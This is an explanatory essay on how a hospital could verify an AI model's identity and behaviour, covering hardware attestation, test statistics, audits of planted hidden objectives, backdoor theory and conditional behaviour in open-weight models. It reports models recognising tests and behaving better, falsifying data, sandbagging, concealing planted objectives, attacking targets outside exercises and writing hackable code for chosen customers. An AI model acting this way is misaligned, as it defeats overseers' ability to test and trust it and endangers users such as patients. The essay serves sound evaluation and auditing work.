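Since 2020, NVIDIA has added a protected area to its AI chips, similar to those some ordinary processors already had. At least in principle, the computer's operator can't read or alter it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that such hardware encrypts its memory with keys the operator never has, detects tampering, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. This signed statement is called an attestation, and a hospital could use one to identify a model.

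1. When the server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it loads. That software then computes a hash of the weights and refuses to run if it is not the expected one.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key. The chip maker has certified that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with a published list. The list must include the hash of the weights that the outside laboratory tested.
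4. If everything matches, the hospital's computer encrypts the patient's record so that only the attested server can read it.

Without the last step, a host could show the hospital an attestation from one server and answer its questions from another. The check on the weights in the first step also matters, because a measurement of the software alone would be the same whichever weights the server loaded afterwards. Likewise, the measurement doesn't cover a system prompt or filter that the host can change while the server is running.

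A hash of the weights reveals nothing useful about them, so a developer can publish it and still keep the model private. A published hash largely removes the need for a public reference copy.

The published list works best as an append-only log, a public record where a company can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. Everyone who consults the log sees the same entries. If a developer updates its model, a new hash appears, and the hospital knows that day that the old test results no longer apply. A developer that wanted to give one hospital a different model would have to list that model where everyone could see it.

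### Apple's cloud service

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a service of the same name, which handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's device. An iPhone sends its data only to servers whose attested measurements match an entry in Apple's public log. Apple promises to log the measurements of all code that runs on the servers and to publish the software within 90 days for researchers to inspect. Apple protects the model's files against tampering in the same way as the code.

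Apple built the service to keep users' data private, so it is an imperfect example of proving a model's identity. Outsiders can confirm which program is running more easily than they can study the model. Dittmar and colleagues had to disable some of a Mac's security features before they could send the model their own questions. They also note that Apple publishes only part of the source code, and that researchers can't compile it into the exact programs that run on the servers. The published code included a check on the signature of an access token, but the servers accepted tokens with an invalid signature. The flaw didn't let anyone in without another valid token, but people who had read only the source code would have wrongly concluded that the servers rejected such tokens.

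Ernst & Young, an outside auditor, concluded in its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) that Apple's controls for setting up and verifying its servers were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The auditor explicitly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI itself, and did not examine the three outside companies that provide physical security at some of the data centres.

In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, using chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestations for the components that could most easily leak users' data now depend on at least two chip makers independent of each other. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

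### What the protection costs

Until recently, hosts had a good reason to avoid protected hardware because it slowed models down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection on NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, made users wait about 21% longer for answers from a small model and up to 30% longer for a larger one. The H100's protection also has gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the chip doesn't encrypt its main memory or its direct links to other chips, and that NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both.

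Asad and Grunseid measured that next generation. On a server with eight B200 chips, protection reduced the amount of text a model could produce by only about 1% to 3% with well-configured software. With standard software, the reduction was 30% to 40%, mainly because the software sent the chips many small instructions and each one now had to cross an encrypted channel. Protection slowed training by 10% to 13%. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have an interest in low figures, though they say NVIDIA has independently reported similar ones. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

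A 3% loss would hardly be noticeable for a hospital's summaries. Whether a host offers attestation therefore increasingly depends on whether its customers ask for it.

### Who the hospital trusts now

The hospital now has to trust the chip maker. If the maker's signing keys leaked, or if it certified a chip that reported false measurements, the hospital could receive a valid attestation for the wrong model. A large chip maker sells to thousands of customers and would gain little from helping one AI developer deceive a hospital, so trusting it is usually better than trusting the developer's own report.

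That argument fails if the developer makes the chips. In the original version of Apple's service, Apple designed the processors, signed the software and trained the model. Its attestations protect well against an intruder or a rogue employee, but someone who thought Apple itself was lying would have less reason to believe them. Apple does have an outside observer monitor the checks on new servers. The version in Google's data centres spreads trust more widely, since Intel and NVIDIA would both have something to lose. Google is less independent, because it also helped build the new models.

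The hospital also has to trust whoever can physically reach the machines. Researchers have broken protections of this kind before, and Apple plans for a skilled attacker who gets hold of a server and defeats some of its defences. It tries to make such attacks expensive on a large scale and to prevent an attacker from steering a chosen user's requests to a compromised server. These measures help against thieves, but the host is harder to guard against because it owns the building and employs the people with the keys. A hospital that suspects its host would be better off if a third company ran the data centre.

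Finally, somebody has to check the attestation. If the hospital checks it with the developer's app, a dishonest developer can make the app display a green tick whatever the server sends. The hospital needs checking software from another source, or staff who can write it.

### What a match is worth

A matching hash establishes which model the evidence is about, but not how good that model is, so it is useful only in combination with tests. In the earlier example with invented figures, a model with a clean report from its developer and a pass on an outside test still had a 2.3% chance of a serious fault if a deceiver could spoil the test. If swapping models were the only way to spoil it, proof that the hospital was getting the tested model would reduce that chance to 0.6%.

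A company can also cheat a test without swapping models. Volkswagen's customers drove cars with the same software as the cars that passed the official test, so comparing hashes would have shown no difference.

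## Can tests and inspection find behaviour that a developer has hidden?

Suppose the hospital has proof that its doctors are using the model that an outside laboratory tested, and the laboratory found nothing wrong. The developer may still have trained the model, deliberately or by accident, to misbehave in circumstances the laboratory did not try. Either way, this is hidden behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only under conditions the tester does not know.

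### What a clean run of tests shows

If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / n.

A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. After 3,000 clean summaries, the hospital can be fairly confident that serious errors occur in no more than 1 summary in 1,000. If it produces 1,000 summaries a week, it could still average one serious error a week. The same rule gives the 300,000 summaries needed to check the Texas company's figure.

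Small tests easily miss rare misconduct. Apollo Research, an outside laboratory, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The comparison figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from only 100 runs. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

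The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. When Apollo's prompts explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This puts the failure rate for those prompts below 0.015%, with 95% confidence. Without the explanation, the rate was 0.17%, more than 11 times that bound. A laboratory that had tested only prompts with the explanation would have calculated a bound that was correct for them but far too low for prompts without it.

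Hidden behaviour can make this problem far worse. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input meets a condition that occurs once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. Anyone who knows the condition can create it on purpose, perhaps by adding a phrase to a patient's record, so the hospital can't ignore the fault just because it would rarely occur at random. Tests can also miss a condition that only becomes common later. For example, a model that began to misbehave on a certain date would pass every test before then.

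### When a model recognises the test

Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though they usually measure only the recognition, which is easier to detect than its effect on behaviour.

Apollo searched the reasoning that Astra wrote before answering for mentions of being evaluated. It found them in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

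The effect on the 3/n bound depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of them and behaves perfectly in those. Only the remaining trials carry information, so the bound rises to

3 / ((1 − r) × n).

If the model recognised half of 3,000 tests, the bound would be 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. The tester could make up for that by running twice as many tests. But this assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test, and a test that offers an obvious chance to do something terrible is probably easier to recognise than a routine one. If a model recognised every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, no number of clean results would give a bound.

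In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which models had opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often written that it recognised the tests, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. The tests were also variations on only three scenarios, so they were far from independent. A tester might learn little more from thousands of such variations than from three trials.

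The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of such awareness as significant and added that the model did not always put it into words.

Anyone with access to a model's internal computation can look for signs that it suspects a test but doesn't say so in its text. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's use of this method on Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed such signs only internally, 1.1% contained a written remark about being tested, and 9.4% were unclear. Someone who read only the text would have missed most of the suspicion. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough, together with its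 other evidence, for it to understand the model's behaviour reasonably well.

Anthropic also suppressed these internal signals in Claude Opus 4.7. The model then deceived people and left out important information more often, by an amount Anthropic called modest. This suggests that the model's awareness of being tested was making its results look somewhat better than they should. But all these measurements come from the developer, and an outsider would need white-box access to repeat them.

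Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra frequently raised the possibility of a simulation in its reasoning, so AISI could not say whether it would have attacked a real target. Even if Astra believed the targets were simulated, that would not be very reassuring, because models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

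Testers can try to make a test look more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to models and had Astra write a new final response to each. OpenAI flagged seriously misaligned conduct in 34 of Astra's responses, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Astra still did better when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, though this check relies on what the models wrote. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there.

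A hospital is in a better position than most testers because it has real work to give the model. It could mix last year's patient records with today's, change the dates, and have its doctors check the summaries of both. The test would be hard for either the model or the developer to detect. The hospital could then put a sound upper limit on how often the model produces faulty summaries for patients like last year's, but not on how often it does so when hidden behaviour is triggered by something that appeared in none of the records.

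### A blind audit of a planted objective

Researchers can test how well audits work by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The planted objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in these programs and to hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model first read synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. Further training then taught it to act on most of these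 biases. One of the 52 was that reward models heavily penalise answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so a model that pursued high scores also had to conceal what it was doing.

Three of the four teams discovered the objective. They had the model's weights and training data. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often label. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover the objective.

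This result is suggestive, but it comes from one game with one model. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with the least access.

The objective could also be partly detected from outside the model. The model had learned to conceal it when speaking as the assistant, so Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead, and 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases. When the model continued a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% of samples did. At that rate, 30 samples would have a 97% chance of containing at least one revealing answer, although an auditor would still have to notice it among the others.

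In Sheshadri and colleagues' replication, however, both tricks almost entirely stopped working after they trained their model to resist questioning. After that training, the model also almost never revealed the objective under automated questioning, even when the questioner already knew it. They found a component inside the model that became active when it exploited the biases, but they knew what they were looking for and could not say whether the component would have helped an auditor who didn't.

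Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to find the sandbaggers among ten models. Several methods, including autoencoders, showed promise only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that this is not strong evidence the methods would have worked in a blind audit. Contag and colleagues likewise knew there was cheating to find when they examined Volkswagen's software after the scandal.

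Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay Marks and colleagues' game. An agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time, often because it stuck to an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Access to the model's internals and a search tool for its training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on other models.

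### How often audits succeed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a larger scale. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring one country's interests, inventing citations about AI safety, or agreeing with users who were wrong. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

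An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
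| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model's answers must begin with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to admit their hidden behaviour.

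The table's last two rows show that extra evidence can hinder an agent. The standard audit focused on a narrow range of scenarios, and agents that read its results asked fewer questions of their own. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, so agents followed false leads.

One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the model had to write the user's messages itself, it invented users from Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A hospital's model might similarly favour one manufacturer's drugs, and a tester who never mentioned that manufacturer would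 see nothing wrong.

Differences between the two set-ups may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier game, in which access to the model's internals was key. Auditors in that game could also search the training data, which AuditBench's agents could not do. Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on the documents they used to plant the objective, while AuditBench used a general one for Llama. The outcome may depend as much on how well the tools suit the model as on whether the auditor can look inside it.

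The developer's training method made the largest difference to the agent's success. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models were trained on demonstrations and then penalised for admitting the behaviour. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that wanted to hide a behaviour would choose the training that made the behaviour hardest to find.

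These figures make it possible to estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a serious fault. Suppose, as before, that 10% of models have one, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

Auditors do raise false alarms, however, and AuditBench can't measure how often, because every one of its models had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In practice, an auditor with ten suspicions would have to work out which were true, if any. Anthropic's blind test of its own audit procedure could detect false accusations because it included two benign models alongside three saboteurs. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence that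 the procedure can catch models that have learned to hide.

Real hidden behaviour may also be harder to find than the behaviour in AuditBench. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside it, which might be absent if the behaviour had emerged gradually. But today's best models would probably be better auditors than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

### Teaching a model to report its own objective

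An auditor could train the model to disclose a hidden objective instead of searching for it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on only 770 short examples. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a school-level question and admitted the mistake when asked. In the other half, it answered correctly and confirmed that the answer was true. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives.

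Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks with an open objective and, in some runs, a secret one. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. The researchers instructed it to keep the objective secret.

Before the extra training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without a secret. The F1 score, which combines the share of secrets an auditor detects with the share of accusations that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. But Li and colleagues recovered between 28% and 100% of the secret's details, depending on the task.

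Practice in admitting small factual errors carried over surprisingly well, but the secrets in this experiment were written instructions that the model could read during the conversation. A model that had acquired an objective through training would have no such text to report, and might be unable to describe the objective even if it were willing. Li and colleagues did not test this case.

The method also requires training the model further, so it needs the developer's cooperation unless the weights are public. Li and colleagues didn't need the weights because they used a training service that OpenAI sold to its customers, but they relied on OpenAI to train the right model. A dishonest developer could refuse to offer such a service, or train a different model and return that. It could also train its model in advance to keep denying the secret, and nobody has shown that the method would still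 work in that case.

### What more access adds

The best tools in AuditBench were black-box ones. This suggests that *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) is too harsh in dismissing most black-box testing as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". But those tools require control over the exact text that the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An ordinary chat window doesn't give testers this control, and developers don't always allow it. For example, Li and colleagues wanted to dictate the opening words of a model's answer, but OpenAI's service had no option to do so.

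Even ordinary answers can contain more evidence than a reader can see. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a small language model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, and then removed any answer that looked suspicious. He used a base model, one without later training as an assistant, to score each remaining answer *x* to a question *q*:

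score = log P(x | q, secretly harmful assistant) − log P(x | q, ordinary assistant).

A positive score means that the base model finds the answer more probable from an assistant described as secretly harmful. A single score is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. A set of answers from the secretly harmful model scored higher than a set from the ordinary one about 94% of the time. When he asked GPT-4.1 to tell them apart, it did no better than chance. The method also worked with a base model from another family, so an auditor might not need the developer's own. But the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour to test for it, and the secret was a written instruction, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

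White-box access lets an auditor look for things that a model never writes, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights, which would address developers' worry about theft. The developer mostly decides who gets such access, unless it has published the weights.

An auditor can learn what to look for from the training data. This matters most when the behaviour has a narrow trigger, which the auditor has almost no chance of guessing. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a narrow loyalty in several models and found that black-box audits largely missed it, while a check of the training data picked out planted examples.

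Each kind of access also gives a dishonest developer a different way to interfere.

| Access | What it adds | How a dishonest developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Evidence of how the model answers typical users | Recognise the tester and serve a better-behaved model |
| Control over the exact text | Prompts that get around what the model learned to conceal as an assistant | Train the model to resist those prompts |
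| Weights and internal computation | Signs of behaviour or awareness that the model does not put into words | Supply different weights, unless the auditor can match their hash |
| Training data | Clues to behaviour that nobody would think to test for | Leave out the incriminating documents |
| Further training | A chance that the model will report its own objective | Refuse, or return a different model |

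Chat is the easiest of these for the hospital to get, and weights are the easiest to authenticate. Training data may be the most revealing but is the hardest to authenticate, because an auditor who receives a million documents can't tell from them alone whether the developer trained on another thousand.

### A limit in principle

Better tools will find more hidden behaviour, but they cannot guarantee finding all of it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of black-box testing will find, and that for some kinds of model even full access to the weights does not help.

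The theorem concerns a developer that deliberately uses cryptography to hide a backdoor. It does not imply that ordinary models contain such backdoors, or that an accidental fault would be equally well hidden. The part about inspecting weights covers only particular, simpler kinds of model, and does not show that a developer could hide a backdoor this way in a large language model. AuditBench's agents found many planted behaviours even with modest tools. But a clean inspection can't completely rule out a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled developer, so a hospital that feared one would also need evidence about how the developer had trained the model.

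## What does publishing the weights settle?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse an auditor access to them or change a copy that a customer has downloaded. The hospital could run such a model on its own computers and test it on real patients' records without sending them to anyone. Publishing the weights takes away much of the developer's power to deceive, but the developer still controlled everything that happened before publication.

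### Three degrees of openness

A developer can offer a model only as a service, publish its weights, or publish the weights together with the training data and code. Companies often call a model with public weights "open source", but weights are more like a finished program than the source code it is made from. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but did not disclose its training data.

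| Claim that a stranger might want to check | Service only | Public weights | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers a given set of questions well | Yes, while the developer allows it | Yes | Yes |
| It is the same model as last month | Only by comparing answers, or with attestation | Yes, by its hash | Yes, by its hash |
| Its internal activity shows no known sign of a problem | No | Yes | Yes |
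| Its refusals survive further training | Only if the developer sells further training | Yes | Yes |
| Its training data contained no advertising for a particular drug | No | No | Yes, if the published data are the real data |
| It came from the data the developer describes | No | No | Partly, by repeating the training |
| It has no rare hidden behaviour | No | No | No |

### What a public copy gives a verifier

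Two evaluations from July 2026 show how much a copy of the weights helps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, took part in both. NIST now calls it CAISSI.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. The two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of the model's hosting arrangements. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability used only one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less precise than their estimates for other models.

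For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the answers. CAISI first repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got the same scores, which suggested that it had set the model up correctly and that Z.ai had reported those scores accurately.

CAISI then used tests that Z.ai had not chosen. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On a benchmark that CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Private questions are better evidence because a developer can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. But the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of tasks, so the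 wider gap doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions.

CAISI still depended on Z.ai for advice on settings. The model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics problems without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A hospital that downloads a model may therefore get worse results than the testers did, even with the same weights.

Public weights also attract testers with different interests. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, CAISI, Anthropic and a security firm called Irregular each assessed its hacking abilities. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had caught the model violating instructions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product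 and gains if customers distrust free ones. But anyone who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating can download the same file and repeat the tests, which nobody could do with a rival's claims about a private model.

CAISI has interests too. When it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That makes CAISI's favourable findings about Chinese models more believable than its unfavourable ones. One favourable finding was that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model worked as an agent. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and reached a similar view of its hacking abilities, but the two institutes work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers would be.

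None of these tests involved summarising patients' records. Testers examine popular models a lot, but mostly for hacking, coding, mathematics and science. The hospital would have to test the model's summaries itself, or find other hospitals that had tested a file with the same hash.

If the hospital keeps the file, the model it uses next year will be the one it tested this year, and the hash also lets it confirm this. But the model won't receive improvements, so the hospital will have to watch for reports of faults and replace the model itself. If it rents the model from a host instead of running its own copy, it again needs a way to check which weights the host is running.

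Publishing a model's weights doesn't stop it from behaving better in tests, and some open-weight models can recognise when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. People write programs as source code, which other people can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson explained how an attacker could corrupt a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

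1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The source code of the password program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the trick.
2. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into any new compiler it produces.
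3. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both tricks from the source code. From then on, all the source code is clean, but the working compiler puts the tricks back whenever someone uses it to build a new compiler.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all software.

David Wheeler found a partial answer, set out most fully in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Suppose a verifier suspects a compiler A that was built from its own source code. The verifier has that source code and an unrelated compiler T.

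1. The verifier compiles A's source code with T. This produces a compiler X, whose machine code differs from A's because T translates in its own way. If T is honest, though, X does what A's source code describes.
2. The verifier compiles A's source code again, this time with X, and gets a compiler Y.
3. The verifier compares Y with A, bit by bit. If A is honest, the two are identical, because X and A both follow the same source code when they translate.

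The comparison works only if a compiler always produces the same output from the same input. If Y and A match, then A does what its source code describes, unless A and T contain compatible tricks. T need not be perfect or even trustworthy in general, because an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in ways that work together. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including the widely used GCC. He deliberately used a corrupted version of one, and the method exposed it.

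Reproducible builds offer a related check for ordinary software. Projects such as Debian, a free operating system, remove causes of variation like time stamps, so that different people who compile the same source code get identical files. If a maker added something to the download that wasn't in the source code, the download's hash wouldn't match the one other people got by compiling the code themselves. Somebody still has to read the source code, because a matching hash shows only that the program was built from it.

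### Where the comparison breaks down

Public weights resemble machine code published without its source code. Users can run the file, copy it and identify it by its hash, but they can't tell from it where its behaviour came from. The weights are like Thompson's compiler in this respect, but Wheeler's remedy doesn't work for trained weights, even if the developer publishes all its data and code.

Wheeler's method relies on an honest compilation having exactly one correct result. Two honest training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. Training also has no counterpart to T, Wheeler's trusted second compiler, because nobody can reproduce the same billions of weights with an unrelated training program.

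Even an exact match would prove less for a model than for a compiler. Source code describes, step by step, what a program will do, so once a verifier knows that a compiler matches its source code, a programmer can search that code for the secret password. Training data consist of examples, often trillions of words of them, and a model can start leaving out allergies even if no document mentions doing so.

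The trick in Thompson's compiler also passes intact from each compiler to the next, while a model's behaviour passes less predictably to models built on it. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that the China Media Project examined a Ugandan chatbot made by further training Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot echoed Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Someone who searched only the Ugandan developers' data for the source of the pro-Beijing answers might have found nothing, just as a reader of Thompson's cleaned source code would have. But further training can also weaken or remove an inherited habit, so each derivative needs its own tests. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models.

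### Why American companies use Chinese models

These limits are central to the debate over Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use such models. In the foreword, they compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace. They wrote that a company that adopts a model also brings in the influence of the people who trained it.

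The companies chose the Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to Smalley's summary of the findings in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

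Customers may not know that they are using such a model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from. The hospital could use such a record to see which earlier models to look up, but it would still be relying on the supplier's word unless someone could check the record against the weights.

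Chinese experts told the state-owned newspaper Global Times that the inquiry was politically driven (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). It may be, but because the weights are public, people with no stake in American politics can check several of the inquiry's claims.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Several behaviours found in Chinese models appear mainly under certain conditions. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive topics in four languages. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A tester who used only English would have missed most of this. European researchers have also found slanted answers on subjects other than China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonia's security, according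 to CEPA, a think tank.

A business would worry more about insecure code than about politically slanted answers. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when told the code was for a US defence contractor.

Anyone with a copy of the model can check a claim like this. Suppose 20% of the programs it writes for ordinary customers have a serious flaw, compared with 23.8% of those it writes for defence contractors. A tester with about 1,900 programs of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Generating that many short programs takes little compute.

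However, the tester has to suspect defence contractors before running this test. Checking 10,000 kinds of customer this way would take about 19 million programs and produce about 500 false alarms.

### An upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported strange behaviour by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it had asked to write a rule for detecting malware. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) describes how the model wrote that it would use no tools, then tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing. Cohere's test environment had no outside connection, so nothing left it. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls, and the model behaved normally when given the same prompt again.

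Because the weights were public, others could investigate without asking Alibaba. Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own experiments. It had the model complete the recorded upload command 64 times, starting just before the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some invalid, which counts against the theory that someone had trained it to send data to one fixed address. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, points out that every replay began after the model had started to use a tool. The replays therefore reveal little about how often the model would start an upload unprompted.

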